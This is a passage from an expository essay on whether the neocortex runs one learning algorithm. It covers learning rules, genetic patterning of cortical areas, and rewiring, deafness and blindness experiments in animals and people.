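| Error | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Weights after one step | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Weights after many steps | about (0.8, 0.8) | about (0.8, −0.8) |

When the same input arrives a second time, the sum of squared errors falls from 1 to 0.2 in both patches. After enough repetitions, patch A's unit responds to overall brightness and patch B's responds to an edge. If patch A then receives an edge, its unit stays at zero, because the two contributions cancel. The rule contains nothing specific to brightness or edges, so the difference comes entirely from the input. A realistic model has many units and several levels, but works on the same principle.

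One algorithm could produce a visual area and an auditory area in this way, but it need not be predictive coding. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, would learn the same two features from these inputs if something kept its weights from growing indefinitely. Nearly any learning rule would produce areas that learn different things from different inputs.

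### Rival learning rules

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, rejects the classic form of predictive coding. That theory requires separate neurons and pathways for predictions and errors, but he argues that the layers of the cortex are too interconnected to keep these signals apart. In the theory, only errors are sent up to higher areas, although neurons there clearly respond to the stimulus itself.

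His alternative, the temporal derivative model, has the same neurons represent first the prediction and then the outcome. The error is the change in their activity between the two moments. In its simplest form the rule is:

change in weight = η × sender's activity × (receiver's activity at the outcome − receiver's activity at the prediction)

The pulvinar, part of the thalamus, would organise the timing. Many weak fibres from layer 6 supply it with the prediction. Then, every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong fibres from layer 5 of lower areas fire in a burst and impose what actually happened. The resulting change spreads back through the cortex, and two-way connections between areas carry it to neurons further from the source. O'Reilly argues that this approximates backpropagation, which computes how much each weight in an artificial network contributed to the error. Backpropagation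 matters to him because no other method has trained networks as capable as today's language models.

Jang and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence for one part of the theory. They made pairs of connected neurons in isolated tissue fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and at another for the next 100, and repeated this ten times. The synapse became stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 spikes per second and weaker when it fell from 50 to 25. Constant firing at either rate produced no net change. This result counts against a simple Hebbian rule, which predicts the most strengthening at a constant 50, where joint activity is highest.

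O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes produce this effect, one that responds quickly to calcium and strengthens synapses, and another that responds slowly and weakens them. The experiment is consistent with that, but it shows only that synapses can respond to a rise or fall in activity. In a living brain, activity rises and falls for many reasons other than a wrong prediction. O'Reilly describes his claim that this is the only sufficient account of learning in the neocortex as deliberately provocative.

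Hebbian learning has two main versions. In one, a little calcium in the receiving cell weakens a synapse and a lot strengthens it, which agrees with a large body of experiments. O'Reilly objects that such a rule only learns which inputs tend to occur together and could not train a deep network. In the other version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change depends on which neuron fires first. Its original results came from isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs, and they do not hold for more realistic activity.

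Another learning rule may operate alongside these. In the hippocampus, a strong signal to a neuron's outermost branches can rapidly change synapses that were active several seconds earlier. Researchers have recently described something similar in layer 5 of the neocortex. If output neurons learn this way while other neurons follow a slower rule, even a single area would use more than one learning rule. The neocortex could still be uniform in the sense that every area uses the same combination of rules.

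### Ten computations for one circuit

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single canonical circuit was misguided. They suggested that the cortex instead contains many kinds of reusable building blocks. In an accompanying FAQ, they listed ten computations that a single circuit would otherwise have to cover.

| Computation | What it involves | Where Marcus and colleagues place it |
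|---|---|---|
| Rapid classification | Recognising something at a glance | Visual system |
| Complex pattern recognition | Recognising patterns spread over space and time | Sensory areas |
| Efficient coding | Representing inputs economically | Sensory and other systems |
| Working memory | Keeping information active | Prefrontal cortex |
| Decision making | Selecting one action over others | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |
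| Routing | Controlling which signals go where | Many areas |
| Gain control | Scaling a response to the surrounding activity | Many areas |
| Sequencing | Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas |
| Transforming variables | For example, turning a target's position into a movement | Motor and higher areas |
| Variable binding | Tying a role such as "subject" to a particular word | Prefrontal cortex with basal ganglia; higher areas |

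The basal ganglia are structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, so two of these computations may not happen in the cortex alone. Marcus and colleagues call the list a preliminary guess, and it doesn't establish that there are ten circuits. The two patches in the worked example came to compute different things with one rule, and a larger network could in principle learn several of the listed computations in the same way.

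Variable binding is the hardest computation to explain with a uniform cortex, because it has to work for words the learner has never seen in a given role. In his talk, Marcus described networks that learned to copy even binary numbers but failed on odd ones, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. The 2014 paper also argued that deep learning had made little progress on language and reasoning, which is no longer true. One proposed mechanism for binding would suit a uniform circuit. If patterns of activity stand for "subject" and "dog", a fixed set of connections could multiply them to produce a pattern for the pair, and the same connections would work for "cat". Nobody knows whether the brain has connections precise enough to do this.

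Marcus and colleagues also explain how tissue that looks uniform could follow different rules. Genes might produce the same layers and cell shapes everywhere but vary the last stage of wiring. Some layer 5 cells could form synapses only with partners that carry a matching molecular label, while identical-looking cells elsewhere adjust their synapses by Hebbian learning. Evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copies in this way. The proposal is a hypothesis, but examining tissue under a microscope or recording field potentials could not rule it out.

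### Byrnes's arguments from gradation and randomness

Byrnes, whose case for learning from scratch is described above, once responded to each of the ten computations. He suggested, for instance, that working memory is just the gradual fading of whatever the cortex is currently representing, and that every area can learn sequences. He has since warned that this early attempt contains mistakes, and two of his later arguments are stronger.

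Some older parts of the cortex have three layers, and zones of intermediate structure lie between them and the six-layered neocortex. Byrnes argues that these zones would not exist if the two regions ran unrelated algorithms. A program that sorts lists cannot turn into one that solves logic puzzles through a series of small changes that each leave it doing something useful. But an artificial network can still learn at every size as its extra layers gradually shrink to nothing.

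This is a good argument against completely unrelated algorithms but a weaker one against the family of modified copies that Marcus and colleagues have in mind, because slightly diverged copies could also form a smooth series. It also depends on the assumption that a smooth change in visible structure goes with a smooth change in function. Beul and Hilgetag look at much the same gradients but conclude that the circuits probably differ.

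Byrnes's other argument concerns pattern separation, in which a large layer of cells mixes its inputs in many random combinations before a further layer learns from them. Suppose an animal needs to detect when exactly one of two inputs is active. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this. But among many randomly connected cells, some will happen to respond only when the first input is active and the second isn't, others will do the reverse, and the next layer can learn to use those cells. The useful cells differ between animals, so the genome can't specify which ones the next layer should use, and the output has to be useless until the animal learns.

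Byrnes thinks small granule cells do this in several parts of the brain. The commenter who questioned his account of initial learning accepted the idea for the cerebellum and for fruit flies, but doubted that layer 4 of the neocortex connects to layers 2 and 3 at random. The commenter also pointed out that motor cortex lacks a proper granular layer. Even if the connections are random, their randomness would support learning from scratch but not uniformity.

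### From similar circuits to one algorithm

Even if anatomists found the same wiring in every area, different areas could still perform different computations. Kunze, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *A model of individualized canonical microcircuits supporting cognitive operations*, simulated one canonical circuit and found that it could either gate signals or hold them in working memory, depending on the balance of excitation and inhibition and on its feedback connections. This result, like the differing proportions of cell types, is consistent with both views.

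A shared circuit might still be useful for many kinds of computation. *Contrast gain control and horizontal interactions in V1* describes simulations by Haeusler and Maass in which a circuit with canonical wiring performed various computations more efficiently than one with random wiring. This advantage could explain why evolution would reuse the pattern, but it does not show how the connections change during learning.

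Supporters of predictive coding say that the canonical microcircuit has the connections their algorithm requires, while O'Reilly finds support for a different algorithm in many of the same layers and in their links with the thalamus. If the same wiring fits two learning rules, finding it throughout the neocortex cannot show that a single rule operates everywhere. Testing synapses directly would be more informative. Researchers could repeat the experiment of Jang and colleagues in tissue from visual, motor and prefrontal cortex, using the same cell types and firing rates. A difference between areas in the direction of synaptic change would be hard to attribute to different settings of the same rule, but Byrnes's version of uniformity allows differences in speed or size.

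## How cortical areas are laid out before birth

Adult cortical areas differ in their cells and probably in their circuits, but we can't tell from adult tissue how those differences arose. Genes may have laid out the areas in the embryo, or signals from elsewhere in the brain may have created them in an initially uniform sheet. In the late 1980s, researchers stated these possibilities as two testable hypotheses.

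### The protomap and the protocortex

Cortical neurons form outside the cortex proper, from dividing cells in a growth layer deep in the embryo's brain. They then migrate outward and settle into layers. In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that this growth layer already contains a map of the future areas, which he called the protomap. On this view, a V1 neuron descends from cells that already have a V1 identity, and it keeps that identity as it migrates. Rakic, Ayoub and colleagues (2009) later described a more gradual process, in which a neuron starts to acquire its basic type at its parent cell's final division and continues during migration.

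In *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?*, O'Leary (1989) argued that the growth layer produces a fairly uniform sheet, and that later influences, especially fibres arriving from the thalamus, divide it into areas. Part of his evidence came from the neurons that send axons to the lower brainstem and spinal cord. In adult rats these neurons occur only in the touch and motor areas, but in newborn rats they occur throughout the neocortex. Those in visual cortex survive but lose the long axon, keeping their branches to other targets.

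The two hypotheses predict different results for the same experiments.

| Experiment | Protomap | Protocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Keep thalamic fibres out of the cortex | Area-specific genes still switch on in the right places | Areas fail to become distinct |
| Change the signals within the early cortex | Areas move or change size | Little changes, as long as the thalamic fibres are normal |
| Graft young cortex into a different area | The graft keeps its original identity | The graft comes to resemble its new surroundings |

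Neither side took an absolute position. O'Leary expected researchers to find molecular differences between regions of the protocortex, including ones that would help thalamic fibres reach the right place.

*Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* (Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003) reports that pyramidal cells in rodents move straight outward, as the protomap requires. An early finding had seemed to count heavily against the protomap. When researchers used viruses to label dividing cells, some of the descendants turned up far apart in the cortex, and sideways movement on that scale would have scrambled any map. Later work showed that most or all of the cells that travel sideways in rodents are inhibitory interneurons, which come from a different part of the embryonic brain.

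### Moving and duplicating the whisker map

Embryos shape many organs with signalling centres, small groups of cells that release proteins into the surrounding tissue. *Sp8 exhibits reciprocal induction with Fgf8 but has an opposing effect* (Sahara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2007) describes three that may pattern the early forebrain. Each releases different proteins, and the one at the front releases fibroblast growth factors, including FGF8.

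Mice without any FGF8 die before they develop a cortex, so Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove had to change FGF8 locally. In 2001 they introduced genes into the cortex of 11.5-day-old mouse embryos in the womb. After the pups were born, they examined the barrels, clusters of layer 4 cells in the touch cortex of rodents. Each whisker has its own barrel, so the barrels form a visible map of the animal's face.

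Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the frontal areas and pushed the barrels into the back half of the cortex. A decoy receptor, which binds FGF8 before cells can respond to it, moved the barrels into the front half. The barrels also became shorter from front to back with extra FGF8 and longer with the decoy.

A simple model shows how one signal could do all this. Suppose the signal's level falls linearly from c at the front of the cortex to zero at the back, so that it is c(1 − x) at a fraction x of the way back. Suppose also that cells form barrels wherever the level is between 0.4 and 0.6.

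| Level at the front (c) | Barrels begin at x = | Barrels end at x = | Length of barrel region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 (extra signal) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 (signal partly blocked) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The numbers are invented, but the barrels move and change length in the same directions as in the mice. If the signal fell by a fixed percentage with each millimetre, doubling it at the source would move the barrels without shortening them. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori take the shortening as a sign that extra FGF8 makes the gradient steeper.

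Their most striking result came from adding a second source of FGF8 at the back of the cortex. Some of these mice grew extra barrels behind the normal ones, and in several cases the extra barrels formed a second map that seemed to mirror the first. The model also predicts this. With a source at each end, the signal falls and then rises from front to back, so it passes through the barrel-forming range twice, the second time in reverse order.

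The duplicate barrels appeared to receive working fibres from the touch part of the thalamus. In preliminary tests, burning a whisker's root removed the matching barrel from both maps. FGF8 can produce midbrain structures in other parts of the embryo, but here it produced only more cortex. Evidently, the cells were already cortical and FGF8 specified only their position within the cortex.

### From gradients to areas

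Cells respond to these signals by making different amounts of transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action on Cortical COUP-TFI*, FGF8 spreads backward through the early cortex, raising the level of a factor called Sp8 towards the front and lowering Emx2 and COUP-TFI, which promote the development of areas at the back. These factors form overlapping gradients, and a cell's position corresponds to a particular combination of their levels.

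Mice that lack one of these factors have distorted maps. Emx2 and another factor, Pax6, form opposing gradients along the length of the cortex, and removing either one shifts the pattern of area-related genes. The pattern resembles that of mice with extra FGF8 at the front when Emx2 is missing, and that of mice with too little FGF8 when Pax6 is missing. Removing COUP-TFI from the cortex has the most severe effect, in which the primary motor area expands massively and the touch cortex shrinks.

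Mice without Emx2 also have an enlarged source of FGF8, so it is hard to tell from them which factor controls the other. Emx2 may act on the map indirectly, through the signalling centre. More recent work does confirm that the amount of Emx2 matters. Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher*, made V1 larger or smaller in mice by changing the amount of Emx2, and the higher visual areas changed in proportion.

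A smooth gradient does not by itself explain why some areas have sharp borders. In the embryo's spinal cord, pairs of transcription factors suppress each other, so a cell with slightly more of one ends up with only that one, and the gradient becomes a sharp border. In the cortex, the gradients of Emx2 and Pax6 never sharpen into a shared border. COUP-TFI is a better candidate for setting sharp borders, because its expression stops abruptly and the borders between areas break down without it.

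### Area markers without thalamic fibres

These experiments show that signals within the cortex can move areas, but the thalamic fibres moved too, so they could also have contributed. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) separated the two influences by studying mice without the gene Gbx2, in which the thalamic fibres do not connect to the cortex normally. The genes that mark out the future areas before birth still switched on in their usual places.

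Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori review several other results that agree with this. When researchers removed pieces of cortex from mouse embryos at about the time the first neurons were forming and kept them alive in isolation, a marker of the touch areas later switched on in the correct part of the tissue, with clear edges. In two other kinds of mutant mouse, thalamic fibres arrived in the wrong places but the cortical genes kept their normal pattern. When researchers destroyed part of the touch cortex, the touch fibres grew into the neighbouring tissue, but the marker did not spread with them.

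This is strong evidence that the early cortex is not uniform, but it applies mainly to gene expression around birth, and much of what distinguishes an adult area develops later. The touch marker itself fades if it lacks thalamic fibres during a short period around birth.

### Grafts and missing inputs

The case that input directs the development of cortical areas is based largely on grafting experiments. O'Leary and his colleagues moved pieces of cortex from late rat fetuses into different cortical areas of newborn rats, and the grafts' outputs came to match their new locations. Visual cortex placed in the motor region grew axons into the tract that leads to the spinal cord and kept them permanently. Motor cortex placed in the visual region also grew axons into this tract but lost them, while keeping a connection to the superior colliculus, a normal target of visual cortex.

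Bradley Schlaggar and O'Leary then placed visual cortex in the part of the touch cortex where barrels would normally form, publishing the full study in 1991. When fibres from the thalamus grew into the graft, it developed structures resembling barrels. Visual cortex never forms barrels in a normal animal, so its cells must have an ability to respond to whisker fibres that they don't normally use.

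Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Some strains of mice have extra whiskers, and an extra whisker gets its own barrel if enough nerve fibres supply it. In macaques, removing both eyes midway through fetal development eliminated about half the neurons in the part of the thalamus that supplies V1. V1 ended up with about half its usual number of neurons, but its layers had their normal thickness. A strip of cortex that would have belonged to V1 looked like V2 instead and had connections to the opposite hemisphere that V1 normally lacks.

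But some grafts kept their original identity, at least in the connections they attracted. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori describe an experiment in which researchers moved frontal cortex to the back of the brain. The thalamic fibres that normally supply frontal cortex first grew to the front, then turned and travelled a long way back through the cortex to reach the graft. Visual cortex placed in parietal cortex also attracted fibres from the visual thalamus.

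The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Grafted tissue can carry molecular cues that attract particular fibres and still form barrels when whisker fibres reach it. O'Leary conceded that such transplants can show only that area features are "not irreversibly predetermined". A cell might follow its inherited plan in a normal embryo but develop differently when an experimenter moves it.

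Later studies in rodents changed the thalamic input without moving any cortex. *Cortical Cartography* concludes from work by Chou and colleagues (2013) and Pouchelon and colleagues (2014), among others, that thalamic fibres can steer neurons towards a sensory identity after the cells have stopped dividing. When rodent V1 neurons do not receive normal visual input, they shift towards the molecular identity of V2, and the border between the two areas blurs. The shift is to a neighbouring visual area, as it was in the mice whose eyes Chen and colleagues removed at birth.

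The thalamus may also affect how many neurons an area has. In primates, cells in the part of the growth layer that will supply V1 divide faster than those in the rest, which helps explain the unusually high density of neurons that Rockel and colleagues found in V1. Early thalamic fibres may release a substance that speeds up this division. If so, thalamic input helps shape the layer in which Rakic located the protomap.

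### Activity before the senses work

Thalamic fibres could influence the cortex by arriving and releasing chemicals, or through the electrical signals they carry. These signals begin before the senses work, because the thalamus, like the retina, is spontaneously active. As noted above, removing the eyes cannot show which explanation is correct.

Thalamic fibres excite cortical neurons by releasing glutamate. Mice without working NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor, in the cortex have disrupted barrels. This suggests that for barrels to form normally, the fibres must reach the cortex and the cortical cells must also respond to their signals.

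The timing of activity also helps to refine connections within an area. Early in development, competing groups of thalamic fibres overlap in visual cortex. O'Leary describes how they separate as synapses disappear, which depends on the groups being active at different times. Spontaneous activity can produce this difference in timing without visual experience if neighbouring cells in one retina tend to fire together and cells in different eyes do not.

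This kind of refinement could be learning from scratch, as Byrnes suggests of retinal waves. But gradients of signalling molecules place the touch cortex in the right part of the cortical sheet before there is any patterned activity to learn from.

### Human fetal tissue

Researchers can measure gene expression in donated human fetal tissue, though they can't move areas around in human embryos. In *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*, Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues (2021) analysed about 387,000 cells from six areas of the neocortex during the second trimester. The dividing cells that give rise to neurons already differed between the prefrontal cortex and V1, which are at opposite ends of the cortical sheet. Cells from the areas in between were less specialised. Differences between areas became more specific as cells turned into neurons, and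 the genes that distinguished the areas changed quickly, so few of an area's fetal markers matched its adult ones.

Bhaduri and colleagues call this a partial protomap and say that later influences refine it, as the protocortex hypothesis proposes. They also point out that gene expression can only suggest how areas form. Testing the mechanism requires experiments on animals or cultured tissue.

Researchers cannot directly examine the borders between cortical areas with methods that separate cells from the tissue. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, measured the expression of 300 genes in slices of fetal cortex and recorded each cell's position. They covered eight areas and more than 18 million cells, from gestational week 15 to week 34. Across most of the cortex, the mix of neuron types changed gradually from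 front to back.

The exception was the border between V1 and V2, where neuron types changed abruptly in every layer at week 20, although the two areas still looked identical under a microscope. Some types occurred only in V1, while those typical of V2 were also common elsewhere. At week 18 the difference was only modest. The team found no border among dividing cells or migrating neurons, so the border seems to form after neurons have reached the cortex.

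This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that dividing cells differ between areas, because the comparisons involve different areas. Bhaduri's team found the clearest contrast between the front and back of the cortex, whereas V1 and V2 are neighbours. In an analysis that covered more genes, Qian and colleagues also found that immature cells from V1 resembled those from V2 much more than those from prefrontal cortex. An early gradient could therefore separate front from back, and a later process could set the border between V1 and V2.

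Thalamic fibres are the obvious candidates for driving that later process. In humans they reach the cortex by about weeks 12 to 14 and begin to form synapses, through which they pass on spontaneous activity. V1 had a higher density of synapses than V2 at week 20, but not at week 18. Two genes whose expression changes in mouse V1 after birth under the influence of vision were also examined in the human fetus. Both already had the pattern found in mice that have had visual experience, some six weeks before human fetuses open their eyes. Spontaneous activity might do in the womb what vision does in the mouse, but nobody has shown that it does.

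At least one gradient of gene activity in human visual cortex can form before thalamic fibres arrive. In *Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients*, Gomez, Zhen and Weiner (2019) compared 13 visual areas and identified the 200 genes that varied most between them. Some of these genes became steadily more active from V1 forward, and others steadily less active. The first gradient was present by weeks 10 to 12, at or slightly before the arrival of thalamic fibres. The second appeared at weeks 19 to 24, and neither reached its adult level until early childhood.

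Qian and colleagues found a similar V1–V2 border in fetal macaques but not in developing mice or ferrets. Most of the causal experiments have been done in rodents, so they may miss what makes primate V1 so distinct.

### Where an area lies and what it computes

Most developmental biologists now combine the two hypotheses. Signalling centres set up a rough map in the growth layer. The cortex and thalamus then develop their patterns separately, and molecular cues guide thalamic fibres to roughly the right places. The fibres and their activity sharpen the areas and help maintain them. Cadwell, Bhaduri and colleagues (2019) describe the result as serial homology, in which repeated parts, such as vertebrae, develop as variations on a common plan.

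This rules out a cortex that starts out completely uniform, but not a uniform learning algorithm. The genes discussed here determine where an area lies, how large it is, and which fibres reach it, all of which is architecture that Byrnes's hypothesis allows evolution to specify. A gradient of FGF8 can indicate that a cell is two thirds of the way back, but it carries no information about edges, textures or faces.

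The same positional signals could, however, switch on genes that change how an area learns. Palmer and colleagues found that adult neurons of the same subclass build their receptors differently in different areas, and a molecular map would give a developing brain the information it needs to set up those differences. Someone who believes in specialised areas can therefore accept the whole account of gradients and add that the gradients also give each area its own circuitry.

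Grafts come closer to testing what a patch of cortex can compute, because they move it from its original location. But a barrel is an arrangement of cells and fibres, and its presence in a graft does not show that the graft processes touch as well as native tissue does. The duplicate whisker maps were also inconclusive, since Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori could not yet say whether a second map changed how a mouse used its whiskers. To find out what a patch can compute, researchers have to give it unfamiliar signals and then record its responses or test the animal's behaviour.

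## Rewired animals, blind people and amputees

Researchers can give a patch of cortex unfamiliar signals without moving it. In newborn animals, they have redirected nerve fibres so that signals from the eyes reach auditory cortex. Blindness, deafness and amputation are less controlled versions of this experiment. They remove a patch's main input and leave whatever other signals can reach it. If one learning algorithm runs everywhere in the neocortex, a patch that receives different signals should learn a different function, as long as its connections allow it.

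### Sending signals from the eye to auditory cortex

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* credits the rewiring method to Schneider, who destroyed the upper layers of the superior colliculus in newborn hamsters. This midbrain structure normally receives many fibres from the retina. After the operation, surviving retinal fibres grew into parts of the thalamus where few or none usually go. Frost, in hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, in ferrets, added a second cut that deprived the auditory or touch part of the thalamus of its own input. Retinal fibres then formed a substantial new pathway into that part.

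Sur's version of the operation has four stages:

1. One day after a ferret is born, the surgeon destroys the superior colliculus, so many retinal fibres lose one of their normal targets.
2. The surgeon also cuts the fibres that carry signals about sound to the medial geniculate nucleus, the auditory part of the thalamus.
3. Fibres from the retina grow into this nucleus.
4. The nucleus sends its own fibres to the primary auditory cortex (A1), as in any ferret, but the signals they carry now come from the eyes.

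The surgeon doesn't touch the cortex. At this age the fibres from the thalamus have reached the area just beneath it but haven't yet grown into it, so visual signals can influence A1 from early in its development.

Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997), in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, found that the retinal fibres settled in scattered clusters in the auditory thalamus, which did not turn into a copy of the visual thalamus. Later work in Sur's laboratory indicated that a chemical gradient already present in the auditory thalamus helps arrange the fibres. Some of the new pathway's order therefore comes from inherited structure in the thalamus, before any signal reaches the cortex.

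Even so, the cortex changes a great deal. Roe, Pallas and colleagues found in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that A1 in these ferrets contained an orderly map of the retina in place of its usual map of sound frequency. The cochlea, the sensory organ of the inner ear, is in effect a line from low to high frequencies, and in normal A1 the preferred frequency changes along one direction of the cortical surface and stays the same along the other. The retina is a sheet, so a map of it has to use both directions.

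This second dimension more likely comes from changes in the strength of existing synapses and in the wiring within the cortex than from new fibres between the thalamus and the cortex. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, report that rewiring changed the connections between the two hemispheres but not those from the thalamus to the cortex.

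Single neurons in rewired A1 also came to resemble those in V1. Many responded best to an edge at a particular orientation or to movement in a particular direction. But neurons in rewired A1 responded more weakly than those in V1, responded to larger parts of the visual field, and took longer to react when researchers stimulated their inputs electrically.

### A less orderly visual cortex

In a ferret's V1, the orientation that neurons prefer changes gradually across the surface, and at some points all the orientations meet, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for this arrangement in rewired A1. They showed moving stripes at different angles to adult ferrets and measured small changes in the light reflected from the exposed cortex, which indicate where neurons are active. They also recorded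 from single neurons and injected a tracer to find which cells connect to a given spot. They made some of the injections in cortex they had just imaged, so they could compare the connections with the orientation map.

| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes | Clear | Clear | None detected in two ferrets |
| Strength of orientation tuning | Sharp | Same as V1 | – |
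| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Average firing rate (spikes per second) | 14.2 | 13.7 | – |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of those patches | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |

Individual neurons in rewired A1 were as selective as those in V1, but the map they formed was coarser and less regular, with a quarter as many pinwheels. The long-range connections in rewired A1 were partway between the normal auditory and visual patterns. As in V1, they tended to link places that responded most to the same orientation. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than V1.

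The firing rates in the table are surprisingly high, given the weaker responses in the earlier recordings. Sharma and colleagues recorded from the upper layers after using imaging to locate the visual responses, so they may have sampled the most responsive tissue. The maps also come from only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

If the neocortex runs a shared learning algorithm, we would expect A1 to develop orientation tuning when it receives visual signals. A1 could have developed this tuning in the same way as the edge-detecting unit in the worked example of predictive coding. The result also fits the stem-cell comparison, in which every patch of cortex inherits the same set of programs and switches on the visual one when visual signals arrive.

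The intermediate map slightly favours learning. A patch that had switched on a complete visual program might be expected to lay out its modules as V1 does, whereas a patch that started with auditory wiring and learned from visual input could well end up with a mixture. But a stored program could also produce a distorted map in unsuitable tissue. Some of the disorder could also come from the input rather than from limits of the cortex, because most retinal fibres in the new pathway come from W cells, while V1 gets most of its input from two other classes of retinal cell.

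### What the rewired ferrets could see

An animal might have neurons that respond to edges without being able to use those neurons to see. To test this, Laurie von Melchner, Sandra Pallas and Sur rewired one hemisphere in each of several ferrets and trained the animals to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. Each ferret could learn what a light was through its other hemisphere, which still had normal vision. The team then showed lights in the part of the visual field where only the rewired pathway could detect them.

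The ferrets responded to flashes that reached the primary auditory cortex (A1) as lights. If a patch's position in the brain determined the experience it produces, these flashes should have seemed like sounds. Destroying the normal visual thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired A1 severely reduced the animal's response to light but not to sound, presumably because the other hemisphere could still process sound.

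Using the new pathway, the ferrets could distinguish striped patterns of different fineness, but they could not detect stripes as fine as the normal pathway can resolve. Surgically created pathways have also guided visual behaviour in hamsters that had lost the normal route from the retina to V1.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, call the ferret experiment a powerful demonstration, although they deny that cortex ever takes on a truly new function. They use the word "reorganisation" only if a patch of cortex receives an input that it lacks in a normal animal, the patch performs a computation that it does not normally perform, and both changes matter for behaviour.

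In their view, the ferrets do not meet all three. The input was new, and the orientation map looked like a new computation, but the behavioural test only required the animals to detect a light, which doesn't depend on orientation tuning. This objection understates the results a little, because telling apart stripes of different widths takes more than detecting a light, but no test described so far required the ferrets to use orientation. Training them to choose between vertical and horizontal stripes using only the rewired pathway would address the objection directly.

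Makin and Krakauer attribute this to similar basic circuits in A1 and V1, which they describe in much the same terms as the canonical microcircuit. They quote the ferret researchers, who thought that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". They meant this to show that A1 had not acquired a new computation. But it is also close to Mountcastle's proposal, at least for the primary sensory areas. If A1 and V1 run the same algorithm, A1 does not need a new one to process visual input.

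### When an input is missing from birth

Makin and Krakauer also point out that the ferrets' new pathway required surgery and would never have formed spontaneously. This point calls for some caution, because Hunt et al. (2005), in *Aberrant retinal projections in congenitally deaf mice*, describe abnormal retinal fibres in animals that had not had rewiring surgery. Misplaced fibres may not support sight, but developing axons can evidently take unusual routes without surgery.

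Izraeli et al. (2002) did the reverse of the ferret experiment. They removed the eyes of hamsters at birth, left the auditory system intact, and found that sound activated the visual part of the brain. The auditory signals could have arrived through new fibres or through connections that every hamster has. Normal animals do have some connections of this kind. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports neurons in auditory areas that respond to light, some of which also respond to sound. Sharma and colleagues detected no visual signal in normal A1, but optical imaging combines the activity of many cells and could miss a scattered minority that respond to light.

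Deaf cats provide a better test because researchers have measured both their behaviour and what particular brain areas contribute to it. In the first such study that Makin and Krakauer describe, three cats born deaf were better than three hearing cats at locating objects at the far edge of vision and at detecting motion. Their other visual abilities were ordinary. The researchers then cooled small parts of auditory cortex, which silences them temporarily. Cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds reduced the deaf cats' ability to locate objects to the level of the hearing cats, but no lower. Cooling another area had the same effect on their ability to detect motion.

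A second study tested three cats that had been deaf since they were eight days old. They were no better than hearing cats at turning towards a visual target. But when researchers cooled another auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, the deaf cats almost completely stopped responding to targets on the opposite side. The same cooling did not affect vision in hearing cats.

Makin and Krakauer call this a strengthened version of something already present, because the same area in hearing cats has neurons with similar visual responses, but fewer of them. They also note that cooling a visual area abolished the behaviour in both groups, and conclude that auditory cortex cannot substitute for low-level visual cortex. The experiment doesn't establish this, because visual signals may pass through that visual area on their way to auditory cortex. If they do, silencing it would stop the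 behaviour regardless of what auditory cortex could learn.

Cooling the primary auditory cortex (A1) had no significant effect on the deaf cats' vision, whereas rewired ferrets needed A1 to see with the new pathway. Both species have an A1, so the difference probably lies in the signals that reached it. The ferrets' A1 received a lot of visual input through the auditory thalamus from an early age, and the cats' A1 received nothing comparable. A patch of cortex that doesn't take on a new role after deafness or blindness may therefore be capable of it but lack the necessary connections.

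Deaf cats also show that a missing sense does not erase an area's usual function. Researchers gave cats cochlear implants and recorded from the area that had supported better motion detection. It responded to the implants as well in cats born deaf as in hearing cats. The deaf cats had more visual responses in this area than the hearing cats did, but responses to the implants far outnumbered them.

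### Braille and language in visual cortex

The visual cortex of people blind from birth receives no images, but in brain scans it becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. This activity does not show that the visual cortex contributes to reading, because cortex that has lost its main input might become more excitable and respond to weak signals that a sighted person's brain suppresses.

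Magnetic stimulation provides a more direct test. A coil held against the head produces brief pulses that disrupt activity in the cortex beneath it. In one study, pulses over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, compared with pulses sent into the air. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of the result because pulses over the part of the touch and motor cortex that serves the reading hand had a smaller effect. They argue that if visual cortex had only taken on some extra touch processing, disrupting it should not matter more than disrupting the touch cortex.

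Stimulating V1 in blind people has impaired their processing of word meanings as well as their Braille reading, so the Braille errors may have arisen at a later stage of reading rather than in touch. Marina Bedny and colleagues have reported that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to language, and Bedny has concluded that human cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that an area can take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

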